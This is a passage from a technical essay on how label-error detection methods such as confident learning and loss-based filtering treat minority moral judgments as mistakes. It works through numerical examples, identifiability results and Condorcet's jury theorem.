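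### Which minorities survive

In this dataset, whether the method deletes a dissenting label depends on how many others share it. Where the majority says "wrong", the method deletes dissenting labels if their share is about 18% or less, because the majority's share then reaches the threshold of 0.820. Where the majority says "acceptable", the cut-off is about 20%. The method keeps all the labels of a larger minority, so it preserves evenly split disagreements but removes new views that few people hold.

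Suppose opinion on group C shifts, and a few years later 25 of 100 annotators call the practice acceptable. If the other groups stay the same, the method keeps all 25 labels. A model trained on the cleaned data would go from predicting no support to predicting 25%, without reflecting the growth in between.

The smaller a minority is, the more confidently the method flags its judgments as errors. The dissenters in C have a self-confidence of 0.04, against 0.10 for those in A, so they come first in a list of suspected errors. Their flags also withstand larger model errors. MIT's *Advanced Confident Learning* (2024) calculates how far a model can underestimate a probability before an example drops below the threshold. By the same calculation, the flags would stay even if the model put the probability of "wrong" about 9% too low in group A, or 15% too low in group C.

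Making the method more cautious does not help the smallest minority much either. Northcutt and colleagues mention that a high percentile could replace the average as the threshold, to catch only the clearer errors. With the threshold for "wrong" at the 95th percentile, which is 0.96 here, the method would keep the labels of the hundred dissenters in A but still discard those of the four in C.

The 18% cut-off is specific to these four groups. The thresholds are averages, so they are high when most of the data show strong agreement, and D survives because it is a small controversy in a large, mostly agreed dataset. Suppose a dataset were made up entirely of controversies, with 1,000 labels that split 60 to 40 for "wrong" and 1,000 that split 60 to 40 for "acceptable". Both thresholds would be $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. The majority's 0.60 is above that, so the method would flag all 800 dissenting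 labels. Preference data may be closer to this case than to the four groups, because annotators agree on so few of the comparisons.

In the four-group example, the first cleaning pass removes every small minority, and a second pass flags nothing. After the first pass, groups A, B and C are unanimous, and a retrained model predicts their labels with certainty. The thresholds rise to about 0.977 for "wrong" and 0.974 for "acceptable". Group D is still split 60 to 40, which leaves it further below the thresholds than before.

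Cleaning also makes the model look better. If it always gives the majority's answer, it matches 1,956 of the original 2,200 labels (89%) and, without any further learning, the same 1,956 of the 1,996 labels that remain after cleaning (98%). Zhang, Tian and Chu (2023), in *Usage Frequency and Application Variety of Research Methods*, used cleanlab on a set of research abstracts, and their best classifier's score rose from 0.63 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect. They measured the higher score on the cleaned data, so part of the rise may come from removing examples the classifier would have got wrong.

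### When the text reveals who is judging

So far the model's input has been only a description of the act. Sometimes the text also contains clues about who is judging, as when people describe an incident in their own words and mention their religion or diet. These clues can be informative. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a paper on detecting sexism in Arabic dialects, notes that annotators' beliefs and identities can shape what they find offensive.

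If the dissenters in group A all mention a community whose members usually answer "acceptable", the model can learn this and give their labels a high probability, so the method will not flag them as errors. This is less likely for the four dissenters in C, because a model that trains on three quarters of the data will typically see only three of them.

The same clues that protect disagreement between communities can lead the method to flag dissenters within them. Suppose that 60 of the judges in group D mention a religious upbringing and 40 a secular one. Of the religious judges, 57 say "wrong" and 3 say "acceptable", while 3 of the secular judges say "wrong" and 37 say "acceptable". The group's totals are still 60 for "wrong" and 40 for "acceptable". But a model that can distinguish the two kinds of judge now gives the majority answer a probability of 95% among the religious judges and 92.5%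 among the secular ones. Both are above the new thresholds of about 0.84 and 0.82, so the method flags the three religious judges who accept the act and the three secular judges who object to it. The method flagged nobody in D when the model had no information about the judges.

### When the model's probabilities are off

A model is calibrated if labels it gives a 70% probability occur about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The model in the example is perfectly calibrated, but the method still flags 204 labels. Better calibration therefore cannot protect a small minority when the model already estimates correctly how common their view is.

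Some kinds of miscalibration don't change which examples the method flags. Suppose a model reports $a\hat p + b$ instead of $\hat p$ for every probability of "wrong", where $a$ is positive. The threshold $t$ is an average of these probabilities, so it becomes $at + b$, and the same examples reach it. Northcutt and colleagues prove a result of this kind, provided no example reaches two thresholds at once.

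Distortion that varies between groups can change which labels the method flags. Neural networks are often overconfident, and one might turn a 60% majority into a near certainty. Suppose it gives the majority answer a probability of 99% in groups A, B and C and 95% in D. The threshold for "wrong" rises only to about 0.90, so group D is now above it, and the method flags the labels of all 40 people who think the act acceptable. A model that stays uncertain about contested cases protects these labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compares three ways of training a classifier on posts that annotators variously called hateful or merely offensive. None made the classifier more accurate on the borderline posts, but one made it suitably uncertain about them. This helps with cleaning because an uncertain model flags fewer of the disputed labels.

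Miscalibration can also bias error detection against whichever label is rarer in the dataset as a whole. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) tested four error detectors on 19 datasets of text and tables. Without calibration, the detectors tended to rate examples with rare labels as less trustworthy, and filtering removed those examples faster than the rest. Calibration ended this tendency. In a moral dataset where most acts are labeled acceptable, the same bias would make objections more likely to be removed. One of the four detectors takes its score from confident learning, but it ranks examples by self-confidence alone, without a threshold for each label. The result therefore applies most directly to the library's option of removing the labels with the lowest self-confidence.

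Calibration needs a separate set of labelled examples. A few dozen were enough to help in Chibane and colleagues' tests, so a dataset builder might calibrate on a small set of majority verdicts. But the majority verdict on every act like those in group D is "wrong". A model calibrated on these verdicts would give "wrong" a probability near 100% for such acts, and the method would flag the labels of all 40 dissenters. To keep those labels, the builder has to calibrate the model on the labels of individual annotators.

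## How filters based on training loss pick out label errors

Confident learning assesses a label with a model that never trained on it. Another family of methods follows a model through its training and treats the labels it is slow to fit as suspect. The usual measure of fit is the training loss. For an example with label $y$, the standard version is

$$\ell = -\log p(y)$$

where $p(y)$ is the label's self-confidence. A label with a self-confidence of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11, and one with a self-confidence of 0.1 has a loss of about 2.30. High loss and low self-confidence are therefore the same thing on different scales. Loss-based filters differ from confident learning in when they take the measurement and what they do with it.

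### Why a wrong label tends to have a high loss

A large neural network can eventually memorise almost any label, as Li and colleagues' fully trained image classifiers had done, so the loss is most informative early in training. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in two image collections with random ones. Accuracy on new images peaked before the networks had fitted their training labels, then fell as they fitted the random ones. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks first learn simple patterns shared by many examples and memorise the exceptions later.

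One explanation, from the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), is that each training example pushes the network's internal numbers in the direction that lowers that example's loss. Wrong labels scattered at random push in inconsistent directions, so their effects largely cancel out, while examples that share a pattern push in the same direction.

Dissenting labels are not random, so they don't cancel out like this. Group A of the four-group example has 900 labels of "wrong" and 100 of "acceptable". All 100 dissenting labels push the model toward "acceptable", but the majority outweighs them. If the model starts by giving each answer 50%, both kinds of label have a loss of 0.69. The model's probability of "wrong" then rises to 90%, where the two pushes balance. By that point the loss on each majority label has fallen to 0.11 and the loss on each dissenting label has risen to 2.30.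 Unless something in the text sets the dissenters' examples apart, the model can lower the loss on them only by memorising them one at a time.

### Keeping the examples with small losses

The simplest filter trains the network only on examples it already fits well. The filter drops the examples with the highest losses from each mini-batch, a small random portion of the training data. Because the network's own losses determine which examples are kept, this can reinforce its early mistakes.

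Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, reduce this danger by training two networks from different starting points. Each network selects the small-loss examples in a mini-batch, and the other network trains on them. Han and colleagues compare this to students checking each other's exam papers, because people find it hard to see errors in their own. In epoch $T$ (an epoch is one pass through the data), each network keeps the share

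$$R(T) = 1 - \tau \cdot \min(T/10,\ 1)$$

where $\tau$ is the share of labels that are wrong. The method starts by keeping nearly everything and reaches its full drop rate at the tenth epoch, before the networks have memorised many mistakes. Han and colleagues assumed that $\tau$ was known. On CIFAR-10, with half the labels changed at random, co-teaching classified 74% of test pictures correctly, compared with 49% for ordinary training.

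They also tried dropping more examples than the number of wrong labels. On handwritten digits with 20% of the labels changed, accuracy was 97.3% when the networks dropped 20% of the examples and 99.4% when they dropped 30%. At least a third of the labels dropped at the higher rate must have been correct, but the networks could learn without them because correctly labelled images of the same digit are much alike. Dropping too many examples was harmful when errors were more common, but the digit results show that test accuracy can rise even when a filter discards many correct labels.

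The drop rate matters a lot for moral data because the filter discards that fraction of the labels even if fewer are wrong. The table shows which labels a filter would discard if it ranked all 2,200 labels in the four-group example together, using a model that predicts each group's label shares exactly.

| Share dropped | Labels dropped |
|---|---|
| 5% (110) | The 4 dissenting labels in C and 106 of the 200 in A and B |
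| 10% (220) | All 204 dissenting labels in A, B and C, and 16 of the 40 in D |
| 20% (440) | All 244 dissenting labels, D's other 60 labels, and 136 majority labels from A and B |

The filter again removes the four dissenters in C first. At 20% it also removes all of group D, which confident learning kept, so the model would learn nothing about D from either side.

Adding a second network would not help the dissenters much. Two networks that start from different weights make different accidental mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's. But both train on the same labels, so both will fit the majority's answers best. Once the dissenting labels are out of training, the networks assign a higher probability to the majority answer, which further raises the loss on the dissenting labels and makes them less likely to return.

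### Relabelling in proportion to suspicion

Developers rarely know how many of their labels are wrong. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, estimate it from the losses themselves. If the network fits correct labels first, a chart of the losses should have two humps, a low one for correct labels and a high one for mistakes. Their method fits a curve to each hump. An example's position then gives the probability $w$ that it belongs to the high hump:

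$$w = \frac{\pi_h f_h(\ell)}{\pi_l f_l(\ell) + \pi_h f_h(\ell)}$$

Here $f_l$ and $f_h$ are the curves for the low and high humps, and $\pi_l$ and $\pi_h$ are the shares of examples in each.

The method keeps every example, but replaces part of a suspicious label with the network's own prediction. If $y_m$ is 1 for the recorded label and 0 for the others, $p_m$ is the network's probability for label $m$, and $z_m$ is a copy of that probability which the method holds fixed during the update, the corrected loss is

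$$L = -(1-w)\sum_m y_m \log p_m \; - \; w\sum_m z_m \log p_m$$

For a dissenter in group A who answered "acceptable", the network gives that answer a probability of 10%. If $w$ is 0.8, the new target for "acceptable" is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.28$. The method then trains the network with a target of 0.72 for "wrong", even though this person answered "acceptable".

The procedure doesn't check whether the labels in the high-loss hump are mistakes. In the four-group example, the majority labels in A, B and C have losses of about 0.1 or less, while the dissenting ones have losses of 2.3 or more. These losses form two clear humps, and they would look the same if every annotator had answered carefully.

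### Averaging over the whole of training

A loss from one moment can mislead, because a network's predictions fluctuate as it learns. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) instead maps a dataset with statistics from every epoch. As *Does VLN Pretraining Work with Nonsensical or Irrelevant Instructions?* (2023) explains in applying the method to instructions for navigation, these come from the probability the model gives to an example's recorded label. Over $E$ epochs, an example's confidence is the average

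$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y_i \mid x_i)$$

and its variability is the standard deviation of the same probabilities. Examples with high confidence and low variability are "easy to learn", and those with low confidence and low variability are "hard to learn". Examples with high variability are "ambiguous". According to *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021), the hard-to-learn examples are often mislabelled, and the easy ones are the most frequent kind in a dataset.

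The dissenters' labels in A and C would be hard to learn, since the model soon gives them a low probability and keeps it there. Group D might not be ambiguous, even though people disagree about it, because "ambiguous" here means that the model keeps changing its prediction. A model that settled on 60% for "wrong" would give D's labels middling confidence and low variability. A dataset builder who searched the ambiguous region for moral controversy could therefore miss it.

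The hard-to-learn region can also contain some of the most useful examples. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), which tries to stop models from relying on biases in their training data, focuses on the examples that a deliberately weak model gets wrong with confidence. Many of these were in the hard-to-learn region, along with a significant share of the mislabelled examples, so deleting the region would remove both.

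### Correct labels on rare cases

Loss-based filters can mistake unusual examples for mislabeled ones, even when nobody disputes the right answer. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested ten methods on seven collections of medical images. One collection has about 10,000 pictures of skin lesions in seven classes of very unequal size. Ma and colleagues changed about 20% of the training labels to other classes that a model had rated as plausible, so they knew which labels were still correct.

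Co-teaching kept almost all the correctly labelled images in the largest class. In two rare classes, it discarded every correctly labelled image early in training, and its accuracy on those classes was zero. The correct labels in those classes had higher losses than most of the wrong labels in the collection. Co-teaching's overall accuracy at the end of training was 73%, compared with 80% for a network trained on all the labels with no filter. When half the labels were wrong, co-teaching reached 66% accuracy, compared with 55% for ordinary training.

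A filter can seem to work when judged only by overall accuracy, even though it lowers accuracy on rare classes. Ma and colleagues altered a collection of tissue images so that the largest class had 100 times as many examples as the smallest. On this data, co-teaching had higher overall accuracy than ordinary training but lower accuracy on the rare classes.

Real mistakes were even harder to handle. For one set of eye photographs, community health workers labeled the training images, and experts agreed on the true grades of disease. Co-teaching graded 38% of the test images correctly, compared with 46% for ordinary training, and it failed completely on the last two of the five grades.

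This is the firefighter problem, which concerns rare cases, not dissent. A filter with one cut-off for all labels can also be biased against whichever label is rarer, as Chibane and colleagues found in uncalibrated error detectors. To counter this bias, Ma and colleagues made three changes to another method, including class-specific thresholds, and its accuracy on the eye photographs rose from 45% to 57%. They don't show how much of the gain came from the thresholds, and they consider performance on real medical data still limited.

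### Giving high-loss examples another chance

Some researchers have tried to stop these filters from discarding correct examples with high losses. In *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out that an example may have a high loss because its label is wrong, or because it belongs to an under-represented group and the network has hardly trained on it. Their method averages each example's loss over several epochs, then subtracts a bonus that is larger for examples it has selected less often, which gives those examples a better chance of being used in training. If an example's loss then falls, its label was probably correct, and if the loss stays high, the label is more likely to be a mistake.

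To test this, Xia and colleagues took a set of handwritten digits and removed 99% of the examples of five of the ten digits. They did the same with five classes of clothing pictures. The rare classes then made up about 1% of the training data. They made up between 0.00% and 0.17% of the examples that older methods selected, and between 0.28% and 0.60% of those the new method selected. The rare classes were still under-represented, but in one setting the new method's test accuracy was nearly 30 percentage points higher than the older methods'.

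A trial of this kind should help the firefighters more than the dissenters. If a dataset has two firefighters and both are labeled "acceptable", the network can learn from the text that firefighters are an exception, and no other label contradicts this. The four dissenters in group C are outnumbered by 96 people who gave the opposite answer to nearly the same description. Any change that lowers the network's loss on the four labels raises its loss on the 96, so training reverses it. The dissenters' losses therefore stay high, and they fail the trial.

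Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels*, go about it differently. Their method excludes high-loss examples for part of training and lets them back in at regular intervals with less weight. In one version, an example with loss $\ell$ has the weight

$$\frac{1+\ell}{1+\ell+\ell^2/2}$$

during the intervals when every example counts. A majority label in group A would then have more than 99% of its normal weight, a dissenting label in A about 55%, and a dissenting label in C about 45%. This is kinder to dissenters than a trial they are bound to fail, though the rarest views still count for least.

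### Language data and the meaning of "error"

A skin lesion has a factually correct label, but researchers who test a filter on language often have to ask more people to decide what counts as an error. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) trained language models to classify text, then ranked labels the models had not trained on by loss. When they checked the highest-loss labels in a set of film reviews, 68% were errors, compared with 41% of those flagged by confident learning. Much of this difference may come from the stronger model, because adding confident learning to the same language models changed little.

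Five crowdworkers judged each flagged review, and Chong and colleagues counted the label as an error unless at least three workers endorsed it. Reviews on which no answer had a majority therefore counted as errors, and they made up 358 of the 541 errors that confident learning flagged. A filter could thus get credit for finding a review that people read differently.

For other tests, Chong and colleagues wanted more realistic errors than random ones, so they took datasets with several annotators per item and replaced 5% of the final labels with answers from annotators who had disagreed. In one version, they picked an annotator at random and inserted all of that person's disagreements. This is a reasonable way to imitate mistakes in one of their tasks, marking nouns and verbs. On moral data, the filter that found the most dissent would score best on the same test.

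Chong and colleagues' results also suggest that dissenting labels are harder to detect than the usual experiments imply. Random errors had distinctively high losses, but the losses of the inserted human labels overlapped heavily with those of the original labels. When they flagged as many labels as they had inserted, about two thirds of the flags were correct on the grammar task and slightly under half on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. A loss-based filter would therefore miss many dissenting labels and remove some majority labels instead.

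### A separate output for each annotator

Jinadu and Ding (2023), in *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets*, tried to correct annotators' mistakes without erasing their opinions. Annotators who label thousands of items get tired, and their views may shift from day to day, so some of their labels will be wrong by their own standards. But Jinadu and Ding warn that high loss on subjective data is associated with minority opinion, so ordinary loss-based correction can erase diverse views.

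The study used two datasets. One has 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each marked as hateful or not by at least three of 18 trained annotators. The other has about 58,000 Reddit comments, which 82 crowdworkers tagged with emotions. One comment reads, "I would totally be offended too!" One annotator tagged it as sad, but most others did not. That tag could be a slip or a different reading of the comment.

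Following *Dealing with Disagreements*, Jinadu and Ding gave their model a separate output for each annotator, so that it predicts what each person would say. They then applied the correction of Arazo and colleagues to each output:

$$L = (1-w)\,L_{\text{labels}} + \psi\, w\, L_{\text{guess}}$$

The first part of the loss measures how well the network fits the annotators' labels, and the second measures how well it fits its own predictions of those labels. The parameter $\psi$ sets the weight of the second part. In the earlier example, where $w$ was 0.8 and the network gave the dissenter's label, "acceptable", a probability of 10%, the target for "acceptable" is 28% if $\psi$ is 1, as in the original method, 40% if $\psi$ is 0.5, and 55% if $\psi$ is 0.25.

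The losses formed two humps, which Jinadu and Ding call "agree" and "disagree". If a high loss indicates minority opinion, labels in the low-loss hump should match the majority much more often than labels in the high-loss hump.

| Dataset | Low-loss labels that match the majority | High-loss labels that match the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 55.43% | 48.94% |
| Emotions | 52.84% | 48.65% |

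The differences are only 6.5 and 4.2 percentage points. In the hate-speech data, 45% of the labels were in the high hump. Out of every 1,000 labels, about 475 went against the majority, with about 232 of those in the high hump and 243 outside it. A filter that deleted the whole high hump would keep more than half of the minority labels and delete about 222 majority labels.

One possible reason for such a weak association is that the separate outputs may have worked as intended. If a model has learned that an annotator rarely calls anything hateful, another "not hateful" label from that person has a low loss, even if everyone else disagrees. A high loss would then mean that a label is unusual for the annotator who gave it, which is a much better sign of a slip than disagreement with other annotators.

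The other possibility is that the models had learned too little for their losses to be informative. A model trained in the ordinary way on majority labels answered yes-or-no questions about six emotions correctly between 32% and 52% of the time, mostly worse than random guessing. With separate outputs and correction, accuracy was between 65% and 70%. When three people answer a yes-or-no question, at least two agree, so at least two thirds of the labels on such posts should match the majority, but the hate-speech figures imply a match rate of about 52%. These numbers are weak evidence for or against the claim that high loss marks minority opinion.

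Jinadu and Ding measured success mainly by agreement with majority labels, which is an awkward test for a method meant to preserve minority ones. By that measure, 0.5 was the best of the three values of $\psi$ they tried. They also report how well the model predicted individual annotators' labels, and how much its predictions for different annotators varied. They calculated this variation by multiplying the share of "yes" predictions by the share of "no" predictions, so it cannot exceed 25%.

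| | $\psi = 0.25$ | $\psi = 0.5$ | $\psi = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech: accuracy on individual labels | 59.48% | 63.82% | 58.67% |
| Hate speech: variety of predictions | 14.38% | 13.59% | 13.01% |
| Emotions: accuracy on individual labels | 49.92% | 50.11% | 49.85% |
| Emotions: variety of predictions | 17.74% | 17.53% | 17.46% |

Stronger correction made the predictions for different annotators more alike, reducing variety by about 10% for hate speech and under 2% for emotions. The size of the effect is uncertain because these figures are averages of only two runs, and a graph in the same paper shows the lowest variance at 0.5 instead of 1.

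The best evidence for the method is its accuracy on individual hate-speech labels. Accuracy was highest with moderate correction, as one would expect if some of the labels the method softened were mistakes that made the annotators harder to predict. The gain disappeared with full correction. Jinadu and Ding accept that correcting mistakes makes predictions somewhat less diverse, and that the value of $\psi$ that best matches the majority may not be desirable in every situation, but they offer no rule for choosing $\psi$.

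## Why the labels alone cannot separate dissent from carelessness

Researchers have proved that confident learning and loss-based filtering find exactly the mistaken labels when annotators' mistakes meet certain conditions. These conditions are reasonable for photographs, but moral data can violate one of them in a way that makes the methods flag correct labels as errors.

### What the guarantees assume

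Northcutt and colleagues assume that every example has one true label, $y^*$, which nobody observes directly. The annotator records a label $\tilde y$, and the chance of each mistake depends on the true label but not on the content $x$ of the example:

$$p(\tilde y \mid y^*, x) = p(\tilde y \mid y^*)$$

Under this assumption, annotators can mistake leopards for jaguars more often than for bathtubs (the paper's example), but they are no more likely to mislabel a blurred photo of a leopard than a sharp one.

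For moral verdicts, let $a$ be the share of truly wrong acts that annotators label "wrong", and $b$ the share of truly acceptable acts that they label "acceptable". The following matrix has a row for each recorded label and a column for each true one, with "wrong" first:

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & 1-b \\ 1-a & b \end{pmatrix}$$

The correct labels are on the diagonal. Northcutt and colleagues' first theorem requires each diagonal entry to be the largest in its column and in its row. The column condition means that $a$ and $b$ are both above one half, so correct labels outnumber mistakes within each true class. The row condition, $a > 1-b$, means that annotators use "wrong" more often for truly wrong acts than for truly acceptable ones. If both conditions hold and the model's probabilities match these rates exactly, confident learning flags every mistaken label and no correct ones.

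A second theorem requires only the row condition. It also holds when the probabilities are inaccurate, as long as each stays on the right side of its threshold and no example reaches two thresholds.

In principle, then, confident learning can flag a majority's labels as errors. Suppose there are 1,000 truly wrong acts and 1,000 acceptable ones, with $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.30$, so that annotators call 700 of the acceptable acts wrong. The model gives "acceptable" a probability of 30% on the acceptable acts and 5% on the wrong ones, and the threshold is about 26%. The method therefore flags the 700 mistaken labels, even though they are most of the labels on acceptable acts. (Cleanlab's default settings would remove those flags.) But this works only if the mistakes fall evenly on all acceptable acts, so that annotators condemn returning a lost wallet as often as any other acceptable act.

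Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, prove similar results for filters that keep the examples with small losses, and they too assume that mistakes depend only on the true label. On such data, the best-fitting network predicts every true label if and only if the correct label is the most common one in each true class. The probability it gives a label for an act is the rate at which annotators give that label to acts of the same true class. A correct "acceptable" label therefore has a loss of $-\log b$ and a mistaken one $-\log(1-a)$, so the correct label has the lower loss whenever $b > 1-a$.

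The theorem on losses requires both diagonal conditions. Gui and colleagues tested what happens without them by changing 50% or 60% of the labels in some classes of photographs to one particular other class, and found that some wrong labels had lower losses than correct ones. They left the study of errors that depend on an example's content to future work.

### Mistakes that cluster on one topic

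A society's moral mistakes are usually about particular practices, and people who make them may still judge theft, cruelty and kindness well. In the invented dataset below, annotators are right 97% of the time about everyday acts, but 96% of them condemn a practice that is acceptable.

| Acts | True label | Labelled "wrong" | Labelled "acceptable" | Flagged by confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
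| Everyday harmful acts | Wrong | 970 | 30 | 30 mistakes |
| Everyday harmless acts | Acceptable | 30 | 970 | 30 mistakes |
| The practice | Acceptable | 96 | 4 | 4 correct labels |

On average, this dataset easily meets both diagonal conditions. Annotators correctly label 97% of the truly wrong acts and 89% of the truly acceptable ones. If the mistakes were spread evenly within each class, confident learning would find all 156 of them. Because 96 of them are about one practice, it finds only the other 60 and also flags the labels of the four people who were right about that practice. A loss-based filter would do much the same, since the correct labels on the practice have a loss of 3.22 and the mistaken ones 0.04.

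An auditor would probably approve of this cleaning, because 60 of the 64 flags are right and deleting the flagged labels raises the share of correct labels in the dataset from 92.6% to 95.3%. But among the labels on the practice, the share of correct ones falls from 4% to zero.

Dataset builders can check the assumption that content does not matter, because with two labels it allows only two levels of agreement, one for all the truly wrong acts and one for all the truly acceptable acts. The Reddit posts that Hendrycks and colleagues sorted ranged from at least 95% agreement to an almost even split. Disagreement about such posts, whatever its cause, therefore depends on what they describe.

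### Two worlds with the same data

Content-dependent errors explain how a cleaning method can go wrong, but they don't show whether a better method could get it right. An example with two imagined worlds shows that no method can separate dissent from carelessness if it sees only texts and labels.

In two imagined worlds, 100 annotators each label a description of the same practice, and 96 label it "wrong" and 4 "acceptable". In the careless world, the practice is wrong, everybody thinks so, and 4% of the labels are slips. In the dissenting world, the practice is acceptable, 4% of annotators think so, and nobody slips.

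A program that receives the same texts and labels in both worlds must treat them the same way. If it deletes the four labels, it removes four mistakes in the careless world and the only four correct labels in the dissenting world. A better model would not help, and a million more labels of the same kind would only make the estimate of 4% more precise.

The same point holds for degrees of belief. By Bayes' rule, data change the odds between two hypotheses only if the data are more likely under one of them. Here they are equally likely, so

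$$\frac{P(\text{careless} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{dissenting} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{careless})}{P(\text{dissenting})}$$

The conclusion that the four labels are careless errors may be reasonable, but it depends on what the reader already believes about the practice and about annotators, not on the labels alone.

Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, state the general problem. The rate at which annotators call an act wrong is a sum of two products:

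$$P(\text{labelled wrong}) = P(\text{labelled wrong} \mid \text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong}) + P(\text{labelled wrong} \mid \text{acceptable})\,P(\text{acceptable})$$

Only the left side is observable, and it is 0.96 in both worlds. The right side is $0.96 \times 1 + 0$ in the careless world and $0 + 0.96 \times 1$ in the dissenting world. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that with one label per example, nobody can recover the clean labels without extra assumptions, such as that small losses mean correct labels. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022) likewise notes that error rates that vary with content are unidentifiable without an added constraint.

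Collecting more labels per example does not fully solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues prove that with $C$ possible answers, $2C-1$ labels per example are enough to recover the true classes, except that the names of the classes may be swapped. For a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable", that means three labels. One can then identify a group of acts that annotators call wrong 96% of the time, but not whether the acts in that group are the wrong ones or the acceptable ones. Nguyen and colleagues say the swap is of no concern in practice because one can impose a suitable constraint. This is true for pictures of cats and dogs, but for a disputed practice the obvious constraint is to assume that the more common label is correct, which is the point in dispute.

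*InstanT* (2023) also finds that three labels are enough if they are informative. When there are two possible answers, this means that annotators would label the act differently if the truth about it were different. Moral labels may fail this test too. If people condemn a practice because their parents did, and would do so whether or not it was wrong, their labels are not evidence of whether it is wrong, no matter how many are collected.

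Real data can contain more clues than the example. If annotators slip on 1% of everyday acts and 4% of labels on the practice are unusual, carelessness alone is a poor explanation, unless the descriptions of the practice are harder to read. This inference is sensible, but it assumes that slips are about equally common across topics, which no one can confirm from the labels alone. The two-worlds argument is also weaker for a language model trained on books and websites, because its training data includes information from outside the dataset and may include the dissenters' arguments.

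The two worlds differ in whether the four annotators were sincere and whether they were right. Asking the same people again would help show whether they were sincere, but not whether they were right, because someone can repeat a mistaken answer as firmly as a correct one.

### Why people trust majorities

Cleaning methods need some reason to side with the 96. The best-known one is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that $n$ people vote on a question with two possible answers, that $n$ is odd, and that each person is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

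$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If 101 voters each have a probability $p = 0.55$ of being right, independently of one another, the majority is right about 84% of the time, much more often than any single voter. With 1,001 voters, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

The theorem applies equally when voters are more likely to be wrong than right. If each of the 101 voters is right with probability 0.45, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, and with 1,001 voters it is almost never right. Adding annotators to a question that people tend to get wrong therefore makes the majority verdict less likely to be right.

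To use the theorem, we have to know whether $p$ is above one half for the question at hand. A researcher can check a sample of photograph labels against the facts, but moral questions have no agreed answer key, and the vote alone can't show whether $p$ is high or low. We would expect a split of 96 to 4 if each annotator were right with probability 0.96, and also if each were right with probability 0.04. For most everyday acts, we have good reason to think $p$ is high, since people have long experience of theft and broken promises and suffer when others misjudge them. The reasons are weaker when the people harmed by a practice have no say in the vote, or when the voters benefit from it.

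Condorcet's theorem also requires independent voters. If 61 of the 101 take their answer from the same preacher, the majority always matches the preacher's opinion, and it is right 55% of the time if the preacher is. If the 101 instead belong to five schools of thought of about equal size, and each school votes as a block and is right with probability 0.55, the majority is right about 59% of the time, the same as with five independent voters. Dependence is not always harmful, because people who discuss a question may exchange good arguments and each become more accurate, but their agreement is then weaker evidence than if the same number of people had agreed independently.

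Voters who have never met can also be wrong together, because a question can mislead them all in the same way. Suppose each person is right with probability 0.95 on nine questions in ten and 0.05 on the tenth. Their average accuracy is 86%, but a majority vote among many of them will be right on nearly all the questions of the first kind and wrong on nearly all those of the second. Shared upbringing, interests or ignorance could have this effect on moral questions.

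### Scattered and shared errors

We might hope that a model trained on imperfect moral judgments will become wiser than the people who supplied them, since something similar has happened in chess. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained one model on games between players rated no higher than 1000 and another on games between players rated no higher than 1300, and both models reached a rating of about 1500. The improvement depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable answer. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always plays its most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players it learned from. Individual players blunder in different ways, so the vote removes many of their blunders. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model that reproduces its teachers'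 answers in their original proportions cannot beat the best teacher.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using invented facts and simulated experts. Each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. When each of 100 experts was right about only 20% of the facts, a language model trained on their writings still answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. The mistakes were spread over many different wrong answers, so the right answer could be the most common one even when only a small share of the experts gave it.

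A moral verdict usually has only two possible answers, so everyone who is wrong about an act gives the same answer. If 20% of annotators are right, the other 80% agree with one another, and a model that takes the most probable answer will always be wrong. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts often share misconceptions, and that voting may fail when they do.

They describe two other ways for a model to outdo its teachers. The first works if people write more about the subjects they understand, so that lawyers' comments dominate the data on law. Crowdwork mostly lacks this advantage, because whoever is free takes the next item. The second is generalisation, in which a model combines facts from different experts to answer questions that none of them could. A model might similarly learn from thousands of judgments that causing needless suffering is wrong, and correct its teachers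 by applying this to a practice that nobody has labelled. But once the data contain 96 labels approving of the practice and 4 condemning it, training strongly pushes the model to learn the practice as an exception.

Methods that compare neighbouring examples have the same weakness. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari et al., 2024) replaces each label with the majority label among the examples that a model represents most similarly. If mistakes are random, most of an example's neighbours have correct labels, and one round of voting corrects most of the mistakes. The paper notes an exception for small, especially noisy clusters. A shared moral error is such a cluster, so the vote would replace its few correct labels with mistaken ones.

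Stromberg and colleagues also explain why looking for neglected minorities among a model's errors can fail. Some fairness methods retrain a model on the examples it got wrong, assuming that many of these come from groups it serves badly. When labels are noisy, most of those examples are mislabelled members of the majority. Giving more weight to high-loss labels to preserve moral dissent would therefore give more weight to careless mistakes too.

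### Strong students and weak teachers

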